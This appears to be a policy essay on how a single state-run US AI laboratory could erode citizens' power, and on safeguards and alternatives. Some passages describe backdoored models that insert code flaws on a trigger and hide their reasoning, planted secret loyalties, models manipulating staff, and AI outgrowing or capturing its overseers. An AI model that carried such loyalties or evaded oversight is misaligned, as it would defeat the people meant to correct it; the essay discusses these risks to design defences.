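| Source of influence | What AI could do under any owner | What a single state laboratory adds |
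|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Income shifts from wages to AI profits | The state receives the profits without having to tax anyone |
| Work | Strikes do less damage | The state decides which employers get the best AI workers |
| Military and police service | Machines replace people who could refuse orders | One supplier under government orders builds the machines |
| Consent | Surveillance makes force cheaper | No independent developer can refuse to help |
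| Private wealth | The owners of AI gain power over everyone else | Those owners can no longer buy influence, or resist the state |

Such losses would take a long time, and people might react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But people who were losing their jobs could elect a government that interrupted AI development.

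The political influence of retired people is another reason for doubt. Most no longer work or serve in the army, and they receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Votes can evidently protect people the economy does not need. But workers who expect to retire also have a reason to protect pensions, and no democracy has yet had an economy that needed almost none of its voters.

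### What the record of oil states shows

Some states already fund themselves with money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. If the theory is right, those that sell oil should be less democratic than similar countries without it.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a ten-point scale of democracy five years later. He allowed for income, religion, whether the country was a rich Western one, and its earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

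The link through taxes, which matters most for the comparison with AI, was weaker. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue from ordinary taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Higher taxes also went with more democracy, but the link faded within two or three years. Oil governments may stay in power more because they can pay for patronage and police than because they leave people untaxed.

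Comparing countries with each other has a weakness, since Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A stricter method compares each country only with its own past. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it to data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil or minerals kept countries from becoming democratic.

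Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. Lall reanalysed the data in 2017 with a better method for handling missing values and reached the same conclusion.

Andersen and Ross's explanation is the closest thing to evidence about state ownership. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' local assets or forced new contracts on them, and the money went to the state. The harm to democracy appeared soon afterwards.

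Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so ownership was not the only thing that changed. Some governments got more oil revenue through better contracts, without taking over a company. A country that left its AI companies private but depended on taxing them might come to neglect its citizens in the same way. A state laboratory would create this dependence most directly.

The United States is a long way from relying on an AI laboratory for a large share of its revenue. To supply 30% of federal revenue, about the share oil provides in Norway, a laboratory would have to pay the Treasury more than $2 trillion a year on top of the roughly $5 trillion the government collects now. If automation cut existing tax revenue in half, about $1 trillion a year would be enough.

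Losing oil revenue seems to help democracy. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Government revenue shrank, while pro-democracy protests and competitive elections became more common. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. A state that relied on AI for its revenue might have no such route back to democracy because, as Drago and Laine point out, AI does not run out.

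### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway shows that a country can own a huge source of income and stay democratic. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them. Drago and Laine cite a study of other oil discoveries that shows the same pattern. Most countries became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

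Wealth also seems to protect a country. In Ross's model, an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. The United States is far richer than either example and had elections long before it had AI, so the oil record alone gives Americans little reason for alarm.

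The comparison with Norway may be too reassuring, however. Oil revenue funded the Norwegian government, but it still needed citizens to teach, nurse, fight and run the ministries. AI could do that work as well as replace the revenue from their taxes. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but much weaker evidence that they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

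Rulers' choices matter much more where they don't face fair elections. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. According to figures that Drago and Laine quote, deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The research behind these figures attributes much of the generosity of Oman and its neighbours to their rulers' fear of revolt, and good enough surveillance would reduce that fear.

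### How well AI suppresses protest

The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of local unrest with records of police purchases. In the three months after an episode of unrest, local police bought noticeably more facial-recognition software, along with sharper cameras to use with it.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because police buy most of it in places prone to unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but not what police have already bought. When the weather favoured protest, places with more police facial recognition had less unrest than others. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference.

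The police also hired fewer officers after buying the software, and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. This is an early, small case of the state needing fewer people to control the rest. But the researchers don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far.

Private companies made the software. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones, and such contracts tripled the chance that it would start exporting. The Chinese state got its tools of control without owning the developers, because the contracts gave them a strong commercial reason to help. Private ownership therefore protects citizens only if companies can afford to refuse this kind of work.

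Democracies buy similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six state AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found many of the same faults in democracies and autocracies, such as police using data that other agencies had collected and staff ignoring the rules on human checks, though they had expected large differences.

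Sania and colleagues also found that neither central control nor its absence guaranteed proper oversight. Centrally run systems, especially those run by the army or security services, often escaped formal checks. When several agencies and companies shared a system, each could blame another and nobody was held responsible. The study covered six systems that had enough public information in English, so it can't show how common these faults are. The cases do suggest that keeping several developers would not be enough to protect people from surveillance. A single laboratory would at least make it clear who was responsible, but that helps citizens only if they can find out what it has done.

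### Who would get the good models

Citizens also need good AI, particularly if the state uses it against them. A tax office with a powerful model can examine every return for errors. A taxpayer who disputes the result needs a model that can follow the reasoning behind it, and so does the judge. Newspapers and members of Congress would need one to find what an agency was hiding in a budget of several thousand pages.

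Competing companies have a strong reason to provide such models, because they gain by selling better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Researchers at Forethought warn that a single project would not naturally have this incentive. An ordinary monopoly restricts sales to raise prices, but a state laboratory might have no interest in sales and could reserve its chips for the armed forces and ministries while everyone else waited.

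The wait matters more when models improve quickly. If progress is slow, a defence lawyer with last year's model can still check the prosecutor's work. If it is fast, the prosecutor's model may find patterns in the evidence that last year's model can't be used to check, and the lawyer has to take the result on trust. Free models are some months behind, so they would leave the lawyer in the same position.

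Private companies do not guarantee equal access either. They charge more than many people can pay, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. If Congress wanted, a state laboratory could give every court, school and library its best model for free, which no company would do for long. It could also let many firms adapt its models and compete to sell them, as Forethought suggests. But officials could withdraw these arrangements whenever they became inconvenient, since a laboratory funded by taxes would not soon run out of money, as a company would, if it stopped supplying its models.

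### The case that public ownership gives citizens more power

Citizens have very little say over frontier AI. A customer who dislikes one developer can choose among a few others, but citizens cannot vote a chief executive out of office. Supporters of public ownership want to give them that power.

Schneier and Sanders argue that Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research spending, would supervise AI laboratories more closely than their investors have. A public laboratory could refuse money from advertisers who wanted its models to promote their brands. It could train only on material it had paid for, and weigh the cost of each large training run against the public benefit. Germany and Australia already let the public run AI models on national supercomputers, so parts of this are practical now.

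Public ownership would also remove a private source of political power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their money on shaping laws and public opinion, which would help them earn more. A state laboratory would have no shareholders to enrich, but it would still have a budget to defend, and its director could use the best AI in the country to lobby Congress.

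This case is strongest for the kind of ownership that Schneier and Sanders describe, with open models and locally or regionally owned data centres. An official in Washington who wanted to cut off a newspaper or a state government would need the help of many local utilities, and some would refuse. A single secret laboratory with its own data centres would offer no such protection. Voters also cannot direct a laboratory they do not know about, and even if they knew about it, a national election decides hundreds of other questions at the same time.

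Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company would give the public a claim on the profits without merging the companies. If the shares carried votes, it could also give the public a say in how the companies are run. But if one official voted the public's shares in every company, that official could steer them all, and the companies would be less independent of one another than they seemed.

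### Whether a dividend gives people power or only income

Schneier and Sanders mention that others want a public stake to pay for a national wealth fund or a dividend to taxpayers. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, on November 19, 2026, so a half stake would have been worth about $2,600 per American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would give each person about $100 a year. That is too little to live on, but it would grow if AI took over most paid work.

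A secure income gives people power because they can afford to strike, go to court or support a political party, and workers who no longer fear dismissal can speak more freely. That power depends on the income staying secure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes depends on its citizens, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. Redistribution would then protect people from the market but leave them more exposed to the state.

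Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Many voters were furious, and the next governor won office in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount. Alaskans wanted to keep the dividend, but their power to defend it came from the vote.

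The legal form of a dividend matters as much as its size. If officials set the payment every year and can withhold it from people who protest, citizens become more dependent on the government. Voting shares that citizens owned and courts would protect would give them some control as well as income. Such shares would be hard to combine with a secret state laboratory, because shareholders would want to know what it was doing.

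### What a loss of influence would look like

Nobody would announce that citizens had lost their influence, so people would have to look for signs of the loss in statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including the share of the economy that AI produces, the complexity of new laws, and how much the courts and security services rely on AI. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If AI came to supply a much larger share, that would be a warning.

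| What to measure | Change that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Share of state revenue from AI | It rises while the share from wages falls |
| Share of household income that officials can stop or reduce | It becomes most people's main income |
| Spending on schools and training | It falls although the state is getting richer |
| Number of people in the police, army and civil service | It falls while the agencies' powers grow |
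| Delay before courts, the press and the public get the state's best model | It grows from months to years |
| Appeals that citizens win against automated decisions | They become rare although complaints do not |
| Large protests and lost votes that lead to a change of policy | Officials stop changing course |

No single figure would show whether citizens were losing influence. For example, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people live in extreme poverty. The figures on revenue and jobs would probably change years before anyone's rights did. The last two rows measure influence more directly, but citizens might have few ways left to regain it by the time those rows had clearly changed.

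## How a single laboratory could be limited, and whether the limits would last

If the American government merges the country's AI developers, the President and a few close advisers will probably make that decision. Other people will have more influence over the design than over that decision, because lower-level officials will work out the details. A commenter on Forethought's comparison of one project with several therefore suggested preparing for when the President asks how to make a central project go well.

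Whoever answers him will have to settle the laboratory's legal basis, its leadership, the work it may do, who sees its results, who can stop it, and who else gets its models. The most detailed advice is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She proposes seven features:

1. Channels that carry warnings and dissent to the top
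2. Rules for pausing
3. A board with legal power over the main decisions
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk
5. A unit that tracks rival countries and plans for crises
6. A project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
7. A plan for research that AI does by itself

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her scope and mostly assumes a government that wants to be careful. To judge whether each safeguard would last under a less careful government, readers can ask who could revoke it, how fast, and who would notice.

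### What happened to the inspectors general

Inspectors general look for fraud and abuse inside government departments. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had tightened the law in 2022 in response to earlier firings by Trump (The Washington Times, 2025). The law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, but Trump gave neither.

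Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She saw no irreparable harm, because he could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (Government Executive, 2025). In July 2026, almost 18 months after the email, the two sides were still preparing their main arguments about other remedies.

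The President could thus remove this safeguard in an evening by dismissing the inspectors. The dismissals were widely noticed, but the inspectors did not get their jobs back. Even if he had obeyed the law, it would have delayed their dismissal by only 30 days. At a secret laboratory, the dismissal might be classified, and then Congress could not use those 30 days to hold hearings or threaten to cut the budget.

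### The legal basis and the leadership

A President can set up safeguards by executive order, but he or his successor can cancel them just as easily. An act of Congress lasts longer, which is a drawback if the act gives the laboratory too much power. Congress can grant a power that the President wants with a simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to take that power back over his veto.

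An expiry date solves much of this problem. If the laboratory's authority ends after two years unless Congress renews it, a President who wants to keep the laboratory has to win a vote. The act must also specify what happens to the model weights on that date, because otherwise the laboratory could keep its models after losing its authority.

Congress used to protect officials by letting the President dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court ended this protection for most agencies on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that it is unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve,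 the central bank, on the same day. A new AI laboratory would struggle to claim the same exception.

The President could therefore dismiss the laboratory's director at any time, whatever the act said, though the Senate could reject the replacement. Forethought recommends dividing authority among several senior officials so that none can act alone. This would protect the country from a director who wanted power for himself, but much less from a President who could replace all the officials. Forethought also prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and the President could not rewrite a contract with a company on his own.

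### A laboratory that only trains and tests

A laboratory that does less is easier to limit. In the narrowest design, it does only the first stage of training, called pre-training, and tests the result for catastrophic risks. It may do further training only where these two tasks require it. Half a dozen or more private companies then adapt the model, build products with it and compete to sell them. This removes some of the laboratory's powers but not others:

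| Power | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Setting prices and choosing customers | Passes to competing companies |
| Spending profits on lobbying | Mostly disappears, because the laboratory sells nothing to the public |
| Deciding what products to build | Passes to competing companies |
| Using the newest model before anyone else | Remains |
| Running AI systems that do AI research | Remains, because the laboratory uses them to build the next model |
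| Planting a secret loyalty that every product inherits | Remains |
| Withholding the next model | Remains |

The companies might not be able to remove a secret loyalty. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behaviour away failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning.

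It is also hard to say where pre-training ends and adaptation begins. OpenAI's o3, for example, owed its lead over GPT-4.5 to heavy training in reasoning. If companies may do that kind of training, they are again competing at the frontier. If only the laboratory may do it, the companies do little more than sell the laboratory's models.

Companies that hold their own copies of the weights can keep working if the laboratory cuts them off, but six copies are easier to steal than one. If the companies instead run the model in the laboratory's data centres, officials can end their access in a day. The companies and their customers would notice immediately, however, and the companies would have a motive to fight in court and more money to do so than the defenders of most other safeguards.

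### Rules that also bind the director

The laboratory's models need rules, whatever work it does. Forethought wants them to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the laboratory's security or give a model a secret loyalty. Government models should not serve a party's interests. Orders to military AI should pass through several officials, so that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. The laboratory should also log its own use of its models and review the logs, which would make it riskier for a director to ask a model for a plan to weaken the courts.

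Most security systems are built to stop outsiders and junior staff, but these rules also need protection from the people in charge. Forethought suggests that different teams control different stages of training, and that nobody use a model that lacks safeguards unless several people approve. Better still, the laboratory could avoid making such models. A designated team would then test the whole system by trying to break in and plant a loyalty in a model.

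Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and changing even one weight changes it. It would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty someone planted during training. To look for that, auditors need the training data and code.

### Who sees the results

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe because too few people could notice errors. The people inside would be busy, committed to the project and likely to share assumptions. Most of the experts who could find a flaw in their safety plan would not know the plan existed.

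But another commenter on Forethought's comparison pointed out that every extra person with access is a security risk, because they could leak information, either by talking or by being a spy.

Both sides have a point, because adding reviewers raises both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking what they see. Five reviewers have a 41% chance of finding the flaw and about a 5% chance of a leak. Fifty have a 99% chance of finding it, but the chance of a leak rises to about 39%. Colleagues who share assumptions tend to miss the same flaws, so fifty employees would do worse at finding them than fifty outsiders.

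The best compromise between secrecy and oversight depends on what reviewers see, because a leaked safety plan or test result usually does far less damage than leaked weights or training methods. The laboratory could publish its safety arguments and the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the dangerous details removed, and let a smaller group inspect the rest. Forethought wants that group to include legislators from every major party.

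Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the laboratory's leaders every quarter, whenever a training run passes a new level of computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a set list. Urgent warnings could be modelled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President to immediate threats. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

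Warnings about bad decisions need a different channel, because the person who receives them may have made the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections and has to resolve the dispute. At the AI laboratory, a stand-in could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal.

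Existing law might not protect that employee from retaliation. It covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, but the President could dismiss that inspector as easily as he dismissed other inspectors general.

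### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* (2026) addresses that weakness, noting that every public body now able to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that favours the President. In a state laboratory the conflict of interest would be complete, because the executive branch would also own the developer.

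The Foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

The President cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, but Congress can, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An evaluator in the GAO could therefore report that a model was disloyal but could not order the laboratory to switch it off. After *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the members of a body that gives the laboratory orders, so a body protected from dismissal by the President can only report.

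Congress can make up for some of this through its control of funding. If it funded the laboratory for six months at a time and waited for the evaluator's report before each vote, a director who refused to hand over training data would risk his budget.

### Who can stop it

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of civilian technical experts, modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons plants. No more than three of that board's five members may belong to the same political party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Department of Energy may reject that board's advice, but an act of Congress would give hers binding power.

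Her board would decide whether the laboratory could train a large model with more computing power than before, and whether it could use the finished model for particular kinds of research. The board would have no say in strategy, such as how to negotiate with China, because a say in those decisions would give a few experts too much power.

Each model would have to pass a checkpoint before pre-training, after pre-training, before its first use inside the laboratory, and before it received any new permission, such as internet access. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The model could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a sound safety case for a much more advanced model in time, so her rules would probably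 lead to long pauses.

If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two could block a model. But Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, and the President could now dismiss those two. Congress cannot prevent that, but it can choose a voting rule that keeps the dismissals from clearing the way for the model. If the act requires four votes however many seats are empty, the board cannot approve a model until the Senate confirms a new member. If it requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve the model immediately.

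In January 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases for most of the year. This hurt workers who needed the board's decisions, but at an AI laboratory, a board unable to make decisions would be a safeguard, at least until a Senate friendly to the president confirmed replacements.

Because some dangers would need a response before the board could meet, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. One person on duty would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who requested the halt might have to justify it to the auditors and the risk team within an hour. A credible threat would be reported to the board a few hours later, and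 the board would decide whether to resume training.

The President could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with China. If the data centre had no connection to outside networks, he would have to go through the person on duty. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a spy could misuse the staff's power to halt training. She considers letting employees only request a pause, but that would be slower, and she thinks the safest policy is to let everyone stop a run.

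Managers can weaken this right without repealing it. If the first technician to halt a run loses her promotion, her colleagues will hesitate to halt one, and nobody outside the laboratory will know. The act should therefore let the evaluator see every halt, every refused request and what happened to the employee afterwards.

A long pause would be easier to defend if the government knew what its rivals were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the unit that tracks China separate from the teams that build AI, because those teams might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify working faster. The unit would also prepare for threats of war, theft of the weights and a coup inside the laboratory. Another team, perhaps at one of the national laboratories, would work on how to verify international limits, so that the government had an alternative to racing.

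### Who else gets the models

Forethought would share different abilities with different people. Almost everyone could use models that are good at planning and argument, because the danger is one group having them alone. Hacking tools would go first to people who secure critical systems. The laboratory's staff and auditors would get the models that do AI research, which they need to find sophisticated secret loyalties. Weapons design would stay restricted, and several public bodies would oversee it.

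A promise of "timely" access is easy to break because it sets no deadline. An act could instead require that Congress, the courts and the evaluator receive each model on the day the first government department starts using it. Any delay would then be obvious, provided someone outside the laboratory knew the model existed.

The three questions give very different answers for the main safeguards:

| Safeguard | Who can revoke it | How fast | Who would notice |
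|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | A day | The public, unless the order is secret |
| Authority that expires | Congress, usually with the President | Weeks or months | Everyone |
| Inspector general | The President | 30 days by law, one evening in practice | Everyone, if the post is public |
| Board with binding votes | The President, by dismissing members | A day, but new members need the Senate | Senators and staff |
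| Evaluator in the GAO | Congress, though the laboratory could deny it access | Months, or a day to deny access | Congress |
| Staff's right to halt training | Managers, by punishing its use | Gradually | Perhaps only the staff |
| Rules trained into a model | Whoever controls its training | One further round of training | Outside testers, if they have access |
| Companies that sell the models | Officials, by withholding new ones | A day | The companies and their customers |

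### If the laboratory outgrows its overseers

All these safeguards assume that people can still understand the laboratory and stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how people could lose that ability. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could end up deciding what happened next to the whole world. It might give power back to others, but that would be "the project's choice", and no court could enforce a ruling against the project.

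More oversight might make things worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which is about large networks of AI agents, warns that powerful people or the AI itself could take over a central oversight system and disable it or use it as a weapon. A captured board, for example, could approve whatever the director wanted while the public trusted its approval.

The best answer is to slow the laboratory down early. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the laboratory's research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The board would also have to approve a plan that says which decisions AI may never make. Both limits have to be in place before AI does so much of the research that people can no longer check it.

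Overseers could also use AI. With a model as good as the laboratory's, they could check far more work, but if the laboratory had built that model, it might have the same hidden loyalty. An older model from a different developer would be more independent, though less capable.

Forethought replies that safeguards can help even if a determined leader could remove them. Many people would seize power only if it were easy, and removing safeguards takes effort and alerts others who stand to lose. Powerful people also have more reason to accept limits before they know who will run the laboratory, so Congress should pass the limits before anyone is appointed.

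These answers are persuasive for the laboratory's early years, but none of them would restrain a laboratory that had already become more powerful than its overseers. The limits on training and automated research therefore matter more than any promise of later oversight.

### Reading a bill

Anyone who reads a bill to create such a laboratory should look for the answers to these questions:

1. Does the laboratory's authority expire by itself, and who gets the weights when it does?
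2. Can the President waive any of the limits by declaring an emergency?
3. If the board loses members, does training stop or continue?
4. Does someone whom the President cannot dismiss see the weights, the training data and the records of use?
5. Can a technician halt a training run, and who must agree before it restarts?
6. May employees take classified concerns to members of Congress from both parties?
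7. Who can sue if officials break the rules, and what must the court then order?
8. On what date do Congress, the courts and private companies get each new model?
9. How much may AI speed up the laboratory's research before people have to approve more?

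## How it compares with the alternatives

Even a well-limited laboratory would be a poor choice if another arrangement brought the same benefits with less danger. Two of the five main alternatives would probably also end with a single developer.

### Several regulated companies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how mild rules could become stricter as models grow more dangerous. At first, companies would only have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval to start. Regulators could also block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

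An auditor could check for undeclared training by sending coded queries to random chips in a data centre. A chip that responds late may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's work stays private. A company that broke the rules would lose the right to buy large numbers of the newest chips.

Under a stricter version, independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, guesses that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses those figures as an illustration. In his model, the cap makes American AI safer but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because it slows American companies most when their models are already very capable, which gives a Chinese rival time to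 catch up at a dangerous stage. A single laboratory that slowed down at the same stage would have the same problem.

### A public developer alongside private ones

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), want the government to build its own data centres, hire experts and train its own models, while private companies keep operating. They would also regulate those companies like public utilities. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms. They could not develop models, just as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Google, which designs chips, sells cloud computing and develops Gemini, would have to split up.

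Sitaraman and Pascal mainly want to make the government less dependent on a few suppliers. Their example is Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own AI developer could manage without such a supplier. But it could also manage without one that refused to help with mass surveillance, so this independence would weaken one of the main protections that private companies offer.

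Money is another difficulty. One of the public programmes regarded as a promising start had a requested budget of $455 million, less than 1% of what the industry spends on data centres in a year. A public developer of that size could test other developers' models and serve courts and agencies, but it could not replace a frontier supplier.

### An allied partnership

Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and allied governments, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies pay a share of the cost in return for work and access. Allies would have some bargaining power in an AI partnership because they make essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

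The partnership would begin with a pilot project and one training run. If that went well, it would build larger data centres and then absorb the remaining private projects. It would not need to ban them, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and everyone else would get them a generation later. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. The final stage is therefore a single laboratory with more governments watching it. The US government would probably still make the decisions, while allies could object or leave.

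Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on avoiding misuse. Barnett and Scher rated its misuse risk as low, but they were thinking mostly of terrorists and other outsiders, while Belfield is thinking of a government that abuses its own AI. Both ratings could be right, because a national laboratory could be good at preventing misuse by outsiders but bad at preventing it by officials.

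### An international project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that an AGI project should be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which Comsat represented the United States, rather than on the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The philosopher William MacAskill has turned the idea into a draft treaty for Forethought. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban other frontier training on their territory and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

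The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies and other countries could buy a further 23% of the shares, but companies couldn't vote. If companies bought all of that 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Any four of the nine founders could still block a major decision by withholding their agreement.

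A government that controls the data centres can ignore a vote, so the treaty has physical safeguards too. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of each founding country could shut any of them down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill admits that Washington might reject the shutdown switches. As a milder option, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

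*AGI and World Government* gives the main reason for involving several countries. If the first AGI project gains enough power to govern the world, Forethought wants other democracies to be able to resist a member whose government turns authoritarian. It also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a date for negotiating a permanent one. But the paper considers only this scenario and does not claim that an international project is best overall.

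MacAskill has become less sure that a monopoly is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now expects progress to speed up less when AI begins to improve itself, and thinks it more likely that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for any monopoly, including a national one.

### An agreed halt

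*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping frontier development everywhere. A council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

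*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that limits on computing power would not be enough, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. The draft agreement therefore also bans some research, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They reject an American pause without China because they think it would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

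AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a temporary halt, called Plan A. The United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the other country's companies are doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal failed, each side could destroy the other's newest data centres. Some of these might be in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, whereas a merger would concentrate it.

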